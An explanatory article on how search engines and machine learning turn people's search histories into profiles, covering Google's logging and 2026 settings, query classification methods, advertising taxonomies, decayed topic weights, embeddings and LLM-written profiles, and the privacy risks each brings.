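# Profiling people from their search histories with machine learning, and the privacy risks

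## What a search history contains and who keeps it

Search-history profiling means using a person's past searches to estimate their interests, circumstances or traits. Search engines do it to choose results and adverts, and more recently to shape the answers of the AI assistants built into them. A query is the words, image or speech that a person submits to a search engine. One person's queries over time, usually with dates and clicked results, form a search history. A query log is a search engine's record of many people's queries and clicks. People search for symptoms, debts, legal trouble and former partners, often before they speak to anyone about them, so a history of several years is an unusually private record.

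### One entry in the log

Google's *Key terms*, the glossary to its privacy policy, contains a sample log entry for the search "cars". The entry lists an IP address (the number that an internet provider assigns to a connection), the date and time to the second, the web address that the browser requested, the browser and operating system, and a cookie ID of sixteen characters. The sample is a composite, since it pairs a date in March 2003 with Chrome, a browser that Google released in 2008. The requested web address includes the query, as "q=cars", so any list of visited addresses is partly a list of searches.

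The IP address gives a rough location, because internet providers usually assign addresses in geographic blocks. Google can get a precise location from a cookie named UULE, which sends it from the browser to Google's servers if the person has turned location on. According to Google, the cookie lasts up to six hours.

Search engines also record which results people click, though the sample doesn't include any. *New Court Docs*, an article on the search industry trade site Search Engine Roundtable, quotes a September 2025 opinion from the US antitrust case against Google. For each query, Google records which link the person clicked, how long they hovered over it, and whether and how quickly they came back from the page. It trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of this data. Clicks matter for profiling because they often show what the query meant. Someone who types "jaguar"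 and opens a dealer's page is probably shopping for a car.

### How entries become one person's history

Entries form a history only when an identifier (an account, a cookie or a number) marks them as coming from one person or browser. An IP address is a poor identifier because a provider may assign a new one at each connection. A better one is a cookie, a small piece of text that a website sends to the browser and reads back at the next visit.

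Under its *Privacy Policy* effective from 16 October 2026, Google stores signed-out activity with identifiers tied to the browser, app or device. It stores signed-in activity with the person's Google Account and treats it as personal information. Many signed-out browsers carry a cookie named NID, which Google can use to personalise autocomplete and show adverts. NID expires six months after the person last used it, so it never expires for anyone who searches every week. Signed-in browsers carry the cookies SID and HSID, which last two years and contain an encrypted record of the account's ID and latest sign-in time.

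A person who deletes the cookie that identifies them while signed out gets a new ID at the next visit, which starts a new search history. Signing in to the same account on a phone, a laptop and an office computer combines the searches from all three into one history.

The identifier attached to a search history represents a browser or an account, and is only assumed to represent one person. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the main help page on the subject, warns that a history may contain activity from another person on a shared device or from a second account in the same browser. A profile made from such a history describes a mixture of people.

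### The server copy and the browser copy

An ordinary search leaves a record in two places, one of which is the search engine's servers. People with a Google Account can see their part of that record on a page named My Activity. There they can delete items by hand, have Google delete them automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or keep everything indefinitely.

Google says that deleting data from its servers usually takes about two months, which often includes a recovery period of up to a month in case someone removed the data by mistake. Encrypted backups can hold data for up to six months. Account holders do not control how long Google keeps some other records. It removes part of the IP address from advertising data in its server logs after nine months, and the cookie information after 18 months. It may also keep queries that it has disconnected from accounts for an unspecified period.

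The other copy is on the person's own device, in the browser's list of visited pages, called the browsing history. Chrome lists 90 days of history, according to Google's *Check or delete your Chrome browsing history*. If the person syncs Chrome, the list also goes to their Google Account and their other signed-in devices. Each copy has to be deleted separately. A search removed from My Activity may still be in the browser, according to an older Google help page, and clearing Chrome's list doesn't delete the account's search history. The browser copy is also a security risk, because malware on a laptop can read it without accessing Google's servers.

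People create further copies when they export their history, which Google allows through its Takeout download service. In the European Union, eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, are also due to receive anonymised search data from Google. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ended its *Alphabet specification proceedings* with a decision on how Google must share this data. Removing names may not be enough to make search data anonymous, as AOL's 2006 release of its users' queries with numbers in place of names showed.

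### From history to profile

Four operations make a search history useful to a company or a thief. Software first classifies each query by assigning it to topics from a fixed list, or taxonomy. For example, "knee pain on stairs" might go under health. The software then combines the results into a profile, a stored summary of the person's interests or traits. A search engine personalises its results, adverts or answers by changing them to fit that profile. Anyone who holds the history or the profile can also infer, or predict, traits the person never stated, such as age, illness or income. Researchers call this attribute inference.

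The first step uses a classifier, a model that takes an input and returns one or more categories, usually with a score for each. Developers typically train it on examples that people have labelled. Many classifiers work on an embedding of the text rather than on the words directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For example, a good embedding model places "cheap flights to Lisbon" near "low-cost airfare Portugal", even though they share no words.

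A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, summarise and follow instructions. It can do a classifier's job without special training, so someone can paste in a list of queries and ask for a description of the person who typed them.

Researchers test such models by measuring their precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. Suppose a model examines the histories of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have diabetes, and flags 40 people, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. The model misses 20 people who have diabetes and mislabels ten who don't. Those ten errors do very little harm to an advertiser but may do more to the people mislabeled, depending on who else sees the label.

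### Google's settings in 2026

Google changed its controls over search data during 2026. Previously, Web & App Activity controlled what Google saved, and Search Personalization controlled whether it used that data to tailor results. Google has been replacing these settings with Search Services History and Personalized Recommendations for its search services. Euronews (2026) reported in July that the change would reach people gradually over the following months, and accounts that have not yet received it keep the old controls.

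Existing choices carried over to the new settings, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Anyone who had both old settings on, or both off, has the two new ones set the same way. Someone who had allowed saving but refused personalisation now has only Search Services History on.

Google's "Search services" covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, so the record contains much more than typed queries. Google saves the results a person views, the adverts they click, the places they look at in Maps, the travel they book and the news articles they read. It also saves their device type, language and general location, and data from any outside apps they have connected. Chrome, YouTube, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot app save their histories under other settings.

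Conversations are part of this record too. In Google Search's AI Mode, a language model answers in prose and people can ask follow-up questions. Google saves the model's responses with the queries, and people can resume old conversations. The same history can hold recordings and transcripts from Search Live, where people speak to the search engine, as well as images they upload and information from sites they browse with AI Mode. Someone who once typed "eczema cream" may now describe the rash, attach a photograph and say which treatments have failed. That gives a profiling model far more information about them and makes a leak more serious, as leaks of chatbot conversations have already shown.

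The controls overlap, and turning one off stops less than its name may suggest. The table is based on the help pages above and Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*.

| Setting | What it controls | What continues when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Search Services History | Whether Google saves new activity to the account | Google may use recent searches temporarily, collects data that it does not associate with the account, and can still use older history that the person has not deleted |
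| Save Media, a box within Search Services History | Whether Google also saves images, files, audio and video | Google saves the rest of the history |
| Personalized Recommendations | Whether Google fits results, news feeds and AI answers to the person | Google still uses current location, language, device type and recent searches, and keeps the history |
| Personalized ads | Whether Google chooses adverts according to activity on sites and apps | Google still shows adverts, without that personalisation |

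Even with the history turned off, Google can base Personalized Recommendations on the age, gender, and home and work addresses in the account, saved places and liked articles, activity in its other products, and data from linked third-party services. In Google's mild example, AI Mode may explain physics with a tennis example to a person who often searches for tennis, but the same method would work equally well on a person who often searches for a disease.

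### Training AI models on the history

Google also uses saved history to train generative AI models. Google says that it first disconnects the data from the account, then filters out identifying and sensitive information, and that it keeps training data for up to four years. Human reviewers, some from outside contractors, read and rate a portion of the queries and AI responses. Google says it will ask permission before sending a person's media to these contractors. It does not train generative models on saved history from school or university accounts.

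These are the company's own descriptions of its safeguards. A query disconnected from an account still contains any name or street the person typed, unless a filter catches it. The help page gives no figure for how often the filters fail.

Under the policy Google introduced in the summer, people could stop the training only by turning off their history and losing its convenience. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) describes a wave of criticism from users and privacy advocates. Google had announced the policy in an email whose subject line did not mention AI, and many recipients missed it. In August a class-action law firm said it was investigating.

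On 30 November 2026, Google announced a control that lets people keep their history and opt out of having it used to train models (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). McNeal (2026) explains in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* that the opt-out applies to future activity and that the control will arrive worldwide over the coming months. Until it reaches their accounts, people still have to choose between keeping a history and staying out of the training data. The blog post names Search, Maps and Shopping, but Smalley found it unclear whether the control also covers Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, which the summer policy had included.

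If a person opts out of AI training, Google leaves their future searches out of the data it uses to train its generative models. Their search history stays in their account, and Google can still use it to profile them when ranking results, recommending articles and choosing adverts, as far as their other settings allow.

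## How a model assigns a search query to a topic

Before software can profile a person, it has to classify each of their queries by topic. Queries are harder to classify than articles or emails because they are so short. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2006) found in *Query Enrichment for Web-query Classification* that 79% of 800,000 queries from MSN, then Microsoft's search engine, had four words or fewer.

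Short queries are often ambiguous. "Apple" may refer to the fruit or the computer company, and you can't tell which from a dictionary. Vocabulary also changes. In 2005 people were already searching for "podcast", which dictionaries did not yet list. The MSN log contains file names, program code and run-together words such as "wheelbearingproblemsdamage", along with strings like "dddddfdfdfdfdf" that have no topic.

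People find the task hard too. Three people labelled 800 of the MSN queries, choosing up to five topics for each from a list of 67. One of them chose 2.4 topics per query on average, while the other two chose 3.7 and 3.8. Shen and colleagues measured their agreement with F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The diabetes model in the previous section has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The three labellers averaged only 0.509 when scored against one another. A low machine score on this kind of test is therefore partly due to queries that have no single right answer.

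### Classifiers trained on labelled queries

The most direct method is supervised learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match people's labels for a few thousand queries as closely as possible. A simple classifier of this kind estimates how likely particular words are in queries on each topic. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine that likelihood with a prior, which is the probability of the topic before the software looks at the words:

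P(topic | words) = P(words | topic) × P(topic) / P(words)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the query "jaguar price" can only be about cars or animals. The words have a likelihood of 0.004 in queries about cars and 0.001 in queries about animals. Across all users, animal queries are four times as common as car queries, so the priors are 0.2 for cars and 0.8 for animals. One user's past queries suggest priors of 0.6 for cars and 0.4 for animals.

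| Source of the priors | Cars: likelihood × prior | Animals: likelihood × prior | Probability of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0008 | 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 | 50% |
| This user's past queries | 0.004 × 0.6 = 0.0024 | 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 | 86% |

The last column divides the figure for cars by the sum of the two figures. The same two words are about equally likely to belong to either topic when the user is unknown, but a search history makes the topic fairly clear. The history can also lead to the wrong label, as it probably will for a car enthusiast who wants to buy a toy big cat.

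*DisPA*, by Juarez and Torra, describes a working classifier of this kind. It is part of a browser extension that hides people's interests from search engines by splitting their queries among several false identities. The extension looks up each query in the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites that human editors sorted into categories. If 60 of 100 matching pages are under Sports, for example, Sports starts with a probability of 0.6. The extension then weights each category by how many pages of that kind the person has recently visited. This should put "jordan" under Sports for a basketball fan, although it is also the name of a country and a river.

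Developers now often start with a neural network that has learned general patterns of language, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled examples. *WildSEEK* (2026) describes fine-tuning ModernBERT, a compact language model, to sort people's messages to chatbots by type of request. The fine-tuned model reached an average F1 of 0.82 across the types and made 1,000 predictions in 11 seconds. The researchers had first tried models without task-specific training and found the results unsatisfactory.

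Labels are the expensive part of supervised learning, but a company with many users can get rough ones from the listings people click after a search. In *A Chain-of-Thought Approach to Semantic Query Categorization in e-Commerce Taxonomies*, Duraj, Khan and colleagues at eBay (2026) point out two weaknesses of this approach. Rare queries get too few clicks to learn from, and people can only click on what the site already shows them.

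### Classifying the pages that a query returns

A query may be only three words long, so query enrichment runs it through a search engine and instead classifies the resulting pages, which contain thousands of words.

The method won the 2005 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest that drew 33 teams that year. The teams had to assign each of the 800,000 MSN queries to at most five of the 67 topics. The organisers supplied only 111 labelled examples, fewer than two per topic, which was too few for ordinary supervised learning on queries.

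Shen and colleagues, the winning team, first sent the queries to Google's directory search, which returned pages that human editors had categorised. This worked for about 500,000 queries. Ordinary web search found pages for another 200,000, and Google's "Did you mean" suggestions helped the team find pages for 60,000 misspelled ones. The team then split run-together text into dictionary words and got results for 30,000 more. About 10,000 queries still had no results. The team also collected pages from two other search engines, one of which it had built itself.

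Two kinds of classifier then processed the search results. The first matched the editors' category names to the contest's topics by keyword and synonym, so a page filed under hard drives within computer hardware counted towards "Computers\Hardware". Its matches were usually right, but it missed many queries because about 80,000 of Google's 354,000 categories matched none of the 67 topics. The second was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between examples of one topic and the rest. The team trained it on categorised web pages and applied it to the titles, snippets and addresses of the top 40 results. It found more of the correct topics than the first, and combining the votes of all the classifiers worked better than using any one alone.

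The team's best F1 was 0.444, against 0.405 for the runner-up, and a separate entry had the contest's highest precision, 0.424. Picking five topics at random would give a precision of about 0.075. The winning F1 was not far below the human labellers' 0.509. A year later, *Building Bridges for Web Query Classification* (by Shen, Sun and colleagues, including some of the winners) described a method that beat this result on the same contest data.

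Enrichment works well for new words because they appear on web pages before they appear in dictionaries. It was slow for outsiders because fetching results from Google took nearly a second per query, while the classifiers took a few thousandths of a second. A search engine doesn't have this problem because it has to find the results anyway. Enrichment can mislabel a query when one meaning dominates the web. If nearly all the results for "jaguar" are about cars, the query will be labeled as being about cars even when it comes from a child researching big cats.

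### Comparing embeddings with topic descriptions

Embeddings make it possible to classify queries without any labelled examples. Software computes an embedding for the description of each topic once and stores it. When a query arrives, it computes the query's embedding and picks the nearest topics. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

Here q and t are the embeddings of the query and the topic. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To add a topic, a developer only has to write a description of it.

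Duraj and colleagues compared this method with a slower one in which a large language model works down eBay's tree of product categories. At each level, the model scores each category from 1 to 10 for how well it fits the query, and the software keeps only the best. For "acoustic guitar", Musical Instruments & Gear scored 10, and none of the other 34 top-level categories scored above 4. The software then kept one of that category's 16 subcategories, Guitars & Basses, and three of the 13 categories below that.

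The language model's precision was 86% higher than the embedding method's, in relative terms, and its recall was 3% higher, when both were measured against human judgements on 1,018 queries. The comparison probably overstates the language model's advantage. The embedding method always picked the ten nearest categories, but the human judges had assessed fewer than five per query on average, so many of its picks were bound to count as wrong. Duraj and colleagues also used general-purpose embeddings, although eBay has models trained on its own data that typically do better.

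The tree search takes a lot of compute because it can visit up to a quarter of eBay's categories for a single query, with roughly one model call for each. For millions of queries, Duraj and colleagues suggest using embeddings to produce a shortlist and having the language model score only the categories on it.

### Large language models without task-specific training

The simplest method today is to give a large language model the query and a list of topics and ask which topic fits. Researchers call this zero-shot classification if the request contains no worked examples, and few-shot if it contains a handful. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) includes a complete prompt of this kind, in which the model must choose the best label from six topics, including Health, Shopping and Business/Finance/Employment, and give no explanation.

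Models sort queries well when the topics are broad. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 50,000 real Google queries into 11 topics. Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the queries, and the model agreed with each of them about 90% of the time. The queries came from a collection of information-seeking searches, which are cleaner than a raw log full of file names and typing errors.

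*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) describes a method in which five open models vote on a query's topic, choosing from Google's 25 top-level categories. A label counted only if at least three models chose it. On a sample of 100 queries, agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample excluded queries on which the models had failed to agree, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

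Short queries and finer distinctions are harder to classify. *In a Few Words* (Alexander and de Vries, 2025) tested models on 1,000 Bing queries from a collection whose queries average 3.25 words. The models sorted the queries by intent rather than topic, based on whether the person wanted information, a particular website, or a service such as a download. A set of hand-written rules scored an F1 of 0.743. Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, scored at most 0.693 when prompted. Its recall matched that of the rules, but its precision was 0.692, compared with 0.865 for the rules. It did worse when the prompt included five examples per category or asked it to reason step by step.

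Fine-tuning a much smaller Llama model on 60,000 queries raised F1 to 0.769, slightly above that of the rules that had supplied most of its training labels, but its precision was still lower. Choosing the examples and training the model took almost 12 hours on a specialised processor, while labelling the same number of queries with the rules took ten minutes on an ordinary one. Alexander and de Vries concluded that the rules were the better choice for both cost and effectiveness.

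Those Llama models are more than two years old, but newer work suggests that training on the task still helps. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers* (2026), published in November, tests a model named Jev on 46 datasets from earlier language-processing research. Jev received the original papers' label definitions but no examples, and it did worse than the papers' own methods on 34 of the 46 datasets. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) also reports that fine-tuned models beat most prompted ones at classifying topics, although the prompted models did as well or better at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

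A search engine with years of click data can therefore still benefit from training its own classifier. The change is larger for people with no training data, who can now get usable labels for broad topics by prompting a language model. In 2005, this took a team of specialists and three search engines.

### Advertising taxonomies and sensitive topics

A classifier can only return topics on its list, so whoever writes the list decides which facts about people the software can record. The KDD Cup list included "Health & Fitness", "Religion & Belief" and "Dating & Relationships" alongside harmless topics such as "Landscaping & Gardening".

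The Content Taxonomy of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, is a widely used list of topics in online advertising. It describes the subject of web pages, but software can apply the same labels to queries, either directly or through the pages they return. Version 3.1 has 37 top-level topics, according to Geneea, a company that sells text-analysis software, and these branch into narrower topics. *Zorro* (2019) describes an earlier version with 28 topics at the top level, 341 at the second, and two further levels. One branch runs from Style & Fashion through Women's Fashion and Women's Clothing to Women's Business Wear. Some companies have used more detailed taxonomies, and *Bootstrapping Large-Scale Fine-Grained Contextual Advertising Classifier from Wikipedia* (2021) mentions one from 2007 with about 6,000 categories.

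IAB's separate *Audience Taxonomy* provides shared names for groups of people, covering demographics, interests and what people seem likely to buy. It explains that before these names existed, one data seller might offer "Auto-intenders" and another "In-market for cars", and a buyer could not easily tell that these were much the same group.

The IAB's technical arm, IAB Tech Lab, changed both lists to reduce the risk that companies would use them to produce sensitive data about race, politics or religion. According to IAB UK's *IAB Tech Lab launch Content and Audience Taxonomy updates*, IAB Tech Lab removed names that could describe sensitive groups from version 1.1 of the Audience Taxonomy. In version 2.1 of the Content Taxonomy, it kept the sensitive topics but flagged them to warn companies about storing the labels. The flag does not stop anyone from assigning or storing them. Google supports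 the revised Audience Taxonomy and version 2.2 of the Content Taxonomy in Ad Manager, its system for websites that sell ad space.

Version 2.2 uses "sensitive" in a different sense, to mean material that advertisers do not want beside their brands. It added 11 "sensitive topic" categories, from explicit sexual content to terrorism, each with a level of risk. IAB Tech Lab said Covid-19 had made the change more urgent because many advertisers were blocking useful pages about the pandemic. A page about depression could be safe for a brand and still reveal something private about its reader.

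Google took a stricter approach with Topics, a system in which Chrome assigned topics to the websites users visited and shared a few of those topics with advertisers. People maintained the list of topics by hand and aimed to leave out sensitive categories such as race, religion and sexual orientation, according to Google's *Building a more private web*. Google's *Enhancements to the Topics API* describes a revision that added 280 commercial topics, including "Mattresses" and "Luxury Travel", and removed 160 others, including "Civil Engineering", bringing the total to 469. Google kept the list short so that a person's combination of topics would be less likely to identify them.

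Brave, which makes a competing browser, argues in *Google's Topics API* that no list can separate sensitive topics from harmless ones for everyone. A label for job hunting is harmless for a new graduate but sensitive for someone whose current employer runs the website that receives it. The objection is sound and applies to every taxonomy in this section, although leaving out religion and race still removes some of the most obvious risks.

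### Common errors

Many errors come from treating an ambiguous query as clear, which leads a profiling system to record a guess as fact. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tests whether models can identify queries that need a follow-up question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working from a prompt, flagged too many queries as ambiguous, while the older GPT-4o flagged too few. Small models fine-tuned on deliberately tricky examples balanced these two errors better.

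Neighbouring topics also overlap. When Shen and colleagues searched for pages on "Computers\Hardware" and "Living\Tools & Hardware", about 1,000 of the 10,000 pages for each topic were the same. Errors become more common as the topics get narrower. The software in *Zorro* chose the right top-level IAB topic for 67% of Wikipedia pages but the right second-level topic for only 53%, even though a Wikipedia page has far more text than a query.

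Assigning more topics to each query leaves fewer gaps in a person's profile but adds more interests the person doesn't have. In the KDD Cup experiments, allowing more topics per query raised recall and lowered precision, and F1 was usually highest with four topics. Language models differ in how freely they assign labels. When Duraj and colleagues tested whether models could recognise suitable eBay categories, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 0.862 but missed about a third of the correct matches, while Llama 3 70B had a precision of 0.797 and missed fewer than a fifth.

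Language models sometimes return a label that isn't on the list. In eBay's experiments, commercial models altered category names about 4% of the time, and open models did so more often. Software can catch this by comparing each answer with the list. A valid label on a meaningless query is harder to catch, and is likely when the prompt lists six topics and allows no other answer. The five-model vote avoided this by letting the models answer "Unknown".

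Even when a model assigns a query to the right topic, a conclusion drawn from it about the person may be wrong. One of the MSN queries was "Aldactone", a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. "Health & Fitness" is the right topic for it whether the person takes the drug, prescribes it or is looking it up for a parent.

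## How queries add up to a profile of a person

One search for "Aldactone" reveals little about the person who typed it. A profile combines many queries, so it can show which topics recur and which appeared only once. Software usually stores the profile as a weight for each topic, an embedding that represents the whole person, or a prose description.

### Topic weights

The simplest profile is a list of topics with the share of a person's queries that falls under each. Software classifies every query by topic, counts the queries in each topic, and divides each count by the total number of queries.

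Many systems count the pages people open rather than the words they type. In *Personalizing Search on Shared Devices*, White and Awadallah (2015) built such profiles from six months of clicks, using the categories of the Open Directory Project. They could assign a topic to 88% of the distinct pages clicked. In *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization* (Bennett, White and colleagues, 2012), a click on a Bing result counted only if the person stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds or made no further clicks in that sitting, because people who come back sooner have probably not found what they wanted. The classifier that labelled the pages had an F1 of 0.60, so these profiles contained many wrong topics even when the clicks were informative.

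Topic weights take little computation to update, because the software only adds the latest topics to the stored totals. People can also read them and spot mistakes. But the weights lose every distinction missing from the taxonomy, so someone who commutes by bicycle, someone who watches races on television and someone suing a driver after a crash may all have the same weight for cycling. The totals also lose the order of the searches.

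### Giving old searches less weight

A plain count treats a search from last year like one from this morning. A common remedy is a decayed sum, in which each query counts for less as it ages:

weight of a topic = sum over its queries of 2^(−age / half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes for a query's weight to halve. An invented history of ten queries has four about cycling from 60 days ago, three about debt from 30 days ago, and three about job-hunting from today. With a half-life of 30 days, the sums are as follows.

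| Topic | Queries | Age in days | Weight of each query | Decayed sum | Share of raw count | Share of decayed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 4 | 60 | 2^(−2) = 0.25 | 1.0 | 40% | 18% |
| Debt | 3 | 30 | 2^(−1) = 0.5 | 1.5 | 30% | 27% |
| Job-hunting | 3 | 0 | 2^0 = 1 | 3.0 | 30% | 55% |

The person looks like a cyclist from the raw count but like someone looking for work from the decayed sum. The result depends heavily on the half-life, which the developer chooses. Job-hunting makes up 95% of the profile with a half-life of seven days, but cycling still leads with 38% when the half-life is a year.

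Software can update these sums without going back to the old queries. It multiplies all the stored totals by a single factor based on the time that has passed, then adds the new searches. So it can keep a profile even after deleting the searches it was built from.

When a person stops searching, every topic's sum shrinks by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. If the person in the example searches for nothing over the next 30 days, the three sums fall to 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5, and job-hunting still makes up 55% of the profile. Only searches on other topics reduce its share. A system can detect that the evidence is getting old by also checking the overall total, which in this case drops from 5.5 to 2.75.

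Bennett and colleagues measured a query's age by the number of later queries instead of days. Each later query multiplied its weight by 0.95, so the weight halved after about 14 more searches, however long those took. In the ten-query history, this gives cycling 34%, debt 30% and job-hunting 36%. The old queries keep most of their weight because a person who searches so rarely has few later queries to reduce it.

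In the experiments on re-ranking search results, decayed weights and equal weights performed about equally well. This is only weak evidence against decay, because the histories covered just six weeks and the ranking model also received the current session as a separate input, which already showed what was recent. The choice probably matters more for a history that covers several years.

### Interests within a session

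Researchers call one sitting a session and usually count it as over after 30 minutes without activity. A session profile uses only the searches in the current session, while a long-term profile uses all earlier searches. If the three job-hunting queries in the example make up the current session, the session profile is entirely about job-hunting. The long-term profile is 60% debt and 40% cycling, and doesn't yet include work.

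Bennett and colleagues compared long-term profiles with profiles based on the current session, using eight weeks of Bing logs from about 155,000 regular users. The long-term profile helped most with the first query of a session, which tends to be short and ambiguous, and became less useful as the session went on. By the fifth query, the current session accounted for about half of the improvement over unpersonalised results.

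The best results came from giving the ranking model both profiles and letting it learn how much to rely on each for a given query. Combining all activity into a single profile did slightly worse. A person's usual interests help to interpret "jaguar" when it is the first search in a session, but are mostly a distraction after four searches about zoo tickets.

Long-term profiles built from searches alone are often based on little data. *Query-dominant User Interest Network for Large-Scale Search Ranking* (2023) compares people's search histories with their histories in recommendation feeds, where they only have to tap on what appears. On average, the feed histories were up to 20 times as long. Most queries were also ones the person had not typed before, so software that looks for exact repeats will usually find none.

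### Embeddings of a person

Embeddings help with this problem because they connect queries that share no words. The simplest way to represent a person is to average the embeddings of their queries, giving recent ones more weight by the same decay formula. More elaborate systems train a neural network to convert the sequence of searches into an embedding of the person. Each new query moves the person's embedding slightly, and software can compare that embedding with those of pages, adverts or other people.

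An embedding can keep distinctions that a taxonomy leaves out, such as between commuting by bicycle and watching bicycle races. But someone who opened their stored profile would find a few hundred numbers, none of which stands for cycling or debt, so they would have no obvious way to find or correct a mistake.

Averaging can also produce an interest the person doesn't have. Suppose cycling queries have the embedding (1, 0), debt queries have (0, 1), and a person has searched for each equally often. The average of these queries is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both topics. An advert for bicycle loans with the embedding (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 1 with this average, a perfect match, even though the person has never searched for bicycle loans. Real embeddings have many more numbers, which makes an exact match unlikely, but an average of unrelated interests still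 describes each of them poorly. Developers can reduce the problem by storing several embeddings per person or by averaging only the past queries that resemble the current one.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can read a search history and write a profile in prose. From the ten-query history, it might write that the person is "a keen cyclist who has fallen into debt and is now looking for work." A developer can paste such a description directly into the instructions for a chatbot or AI search assistant, ahead of the person's question.

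People accumulate hundreds or thousands of interactions, and processing all of them for every request is slow and expensive, according to Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*. Their system, built at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, instead writes one profile of up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reuses it for later requests.

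Ju and colleagues trained the profile writer without human labels. A second language model received a profile and had to pick out that person's later activity from a list that included other people's. It also received a piece of activity and had to pick the right person's profile. The writer earned a reward when the second model ranked the right answers highly. They worked with material such as academic papers rather than searches, but the method needs only activity records, so a company could apply it to queries. The method also directly rewards profiles that single a person out, which makes them harder to store anonymously.

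Prose can connect topics in ways that weights can't. In the cyclist's description, debt leads to the search for work. That may be true, but the person could equally be a contented employee who has a mortgage question and is curious about salaries. The history contains only topics and dates, and the model added the connection between them. Later readers of the description may not notice which parts are guesses.

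A summary also leaves things out. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on questions that called for personal advice, using 12-week app histories for 150 invented users. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini Flash scored 3.90 with the complete history and 2.90 with only short facts that a memory system had extracted from that history. All 19 models scored higher with relevant records retrieved from the original history than with the extracted facts, by 0.21 points on average.

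Some requests need no personal information. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that picks past records one at a time and stops when more would not help, sometimes before picking any. On six personalisation tasks, it beat methods that always add a fixed number of records. A company using this method does not need a written profile, but it has to keep the detailed history.

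### Keeping a written profile up to date

Topic weights fade by a formula, but a language model that keeps a written profile has to determine when to remove a sentence. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models update such profiles in *StreamProfileBench*, using more than 120,000 posts by 7,451 real users of five Chinese social platforms over 30 days. The updating problem is the same for searches. At each step, a model received its previous description of a user and a new batch of posts, and wrote a revised description. It then had to predict which interests would appear in the next batch by choosing from a list in which a quarter of the tags were correct.

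Of the 14 models, Gemini 3 Flash did best and found 52% of the correct tags, compared with 24% for random guessing. It found 70% of the interests that continued from earlier batches but only 46% of the new ones. It also chose 48% of the tags that users had dropped, and GPT-5 mini chose 72%. Both models chose fewer than 10% of the tags that were random or merely popular, so their choices reflected each user's interests to some extent but lagged behind changes in them.

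The test probably exaggerates this fault. It counts an interest as dropped if the user's next batch of posts doesn't mention it, but a cyclist may post about other things for a week without giving up cycling. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a search assistant could easily keep describing someone as unemployed after they have found a job, because people rarely make searches that show they no longer need something.

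### Testing profiles on phone logs

In *LogToPersona*, Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues (2026) tested how much small language models can infer from a single day of phone activity. The group works at Samsung and aims to run the models on the phone so that the raw log never leaves it.

The benchmark contains 1,600 synthetic pairs of a persona and a phone log. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, first generated a detailed persona covering eight categories: demographics, work, daily routine, money, health, social life, use of technology, and goals and worries. It then generated a timeline of that person's day and expanded it into a log with times, apps opened, text typed, notifications, calls and movements. Searches are only one of many kinds of clue in the log.

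Nine small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then inferred personas from 500 of the logs. The software required an exact match for facts such as age. For free-text answers, such as occupation and place of residence, it compared the embeddings of the predicted and true answers. On the complete logs, the models scored between 69.3 and 77.3 out of 100.

A day's log averaged 29,700 tokens, which takes up a lot of memory on a phone. Alajrami and colleagues therefore removed repetitive entries. Their software computed an embedding for each entry, went through the day in order, and deleted any entry that closely resembled one it had already kept. This removed 61% of the text on average. No model's score fell by more than 0.4 points, and one model's rose by 2.8.

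| Version of the log | Average length in tokens | Range of scores across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29,700 | 69.3 to 77.3 |
| Exact repeats removed | 13,400 | 69.5 to 78.6 |
| Similar entries removed | 11,600 | 69.3 to 77.5 |
| Random half of the entries kept | 14,800 | 62.1 to 74.1 |

A few distinctive events seem to reveal most of what the models can find, and repeated events add little. Deleting entries at random lowered the models' scores more than deleting repeats did, presumably because it sometimes removed distinctive events, but eight of the nine models still lost less than 3.5 points. On this evidence, deleting a random half of a day's activity hides very little about a person.

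Comparing embeddings gives partial credit for near misses, and even unrelated phrases can score well above zero, so a score of 77 doesn't mean that a model got 77% of the facts right. The benchmark also doesn't test how well a model guesses the persona without a log, so it isn't clear how many of the 77 points come from the log. The average could hide large differences between traits, because a list of favourite apps is much easier to read off a phone log than someone's financial worries.

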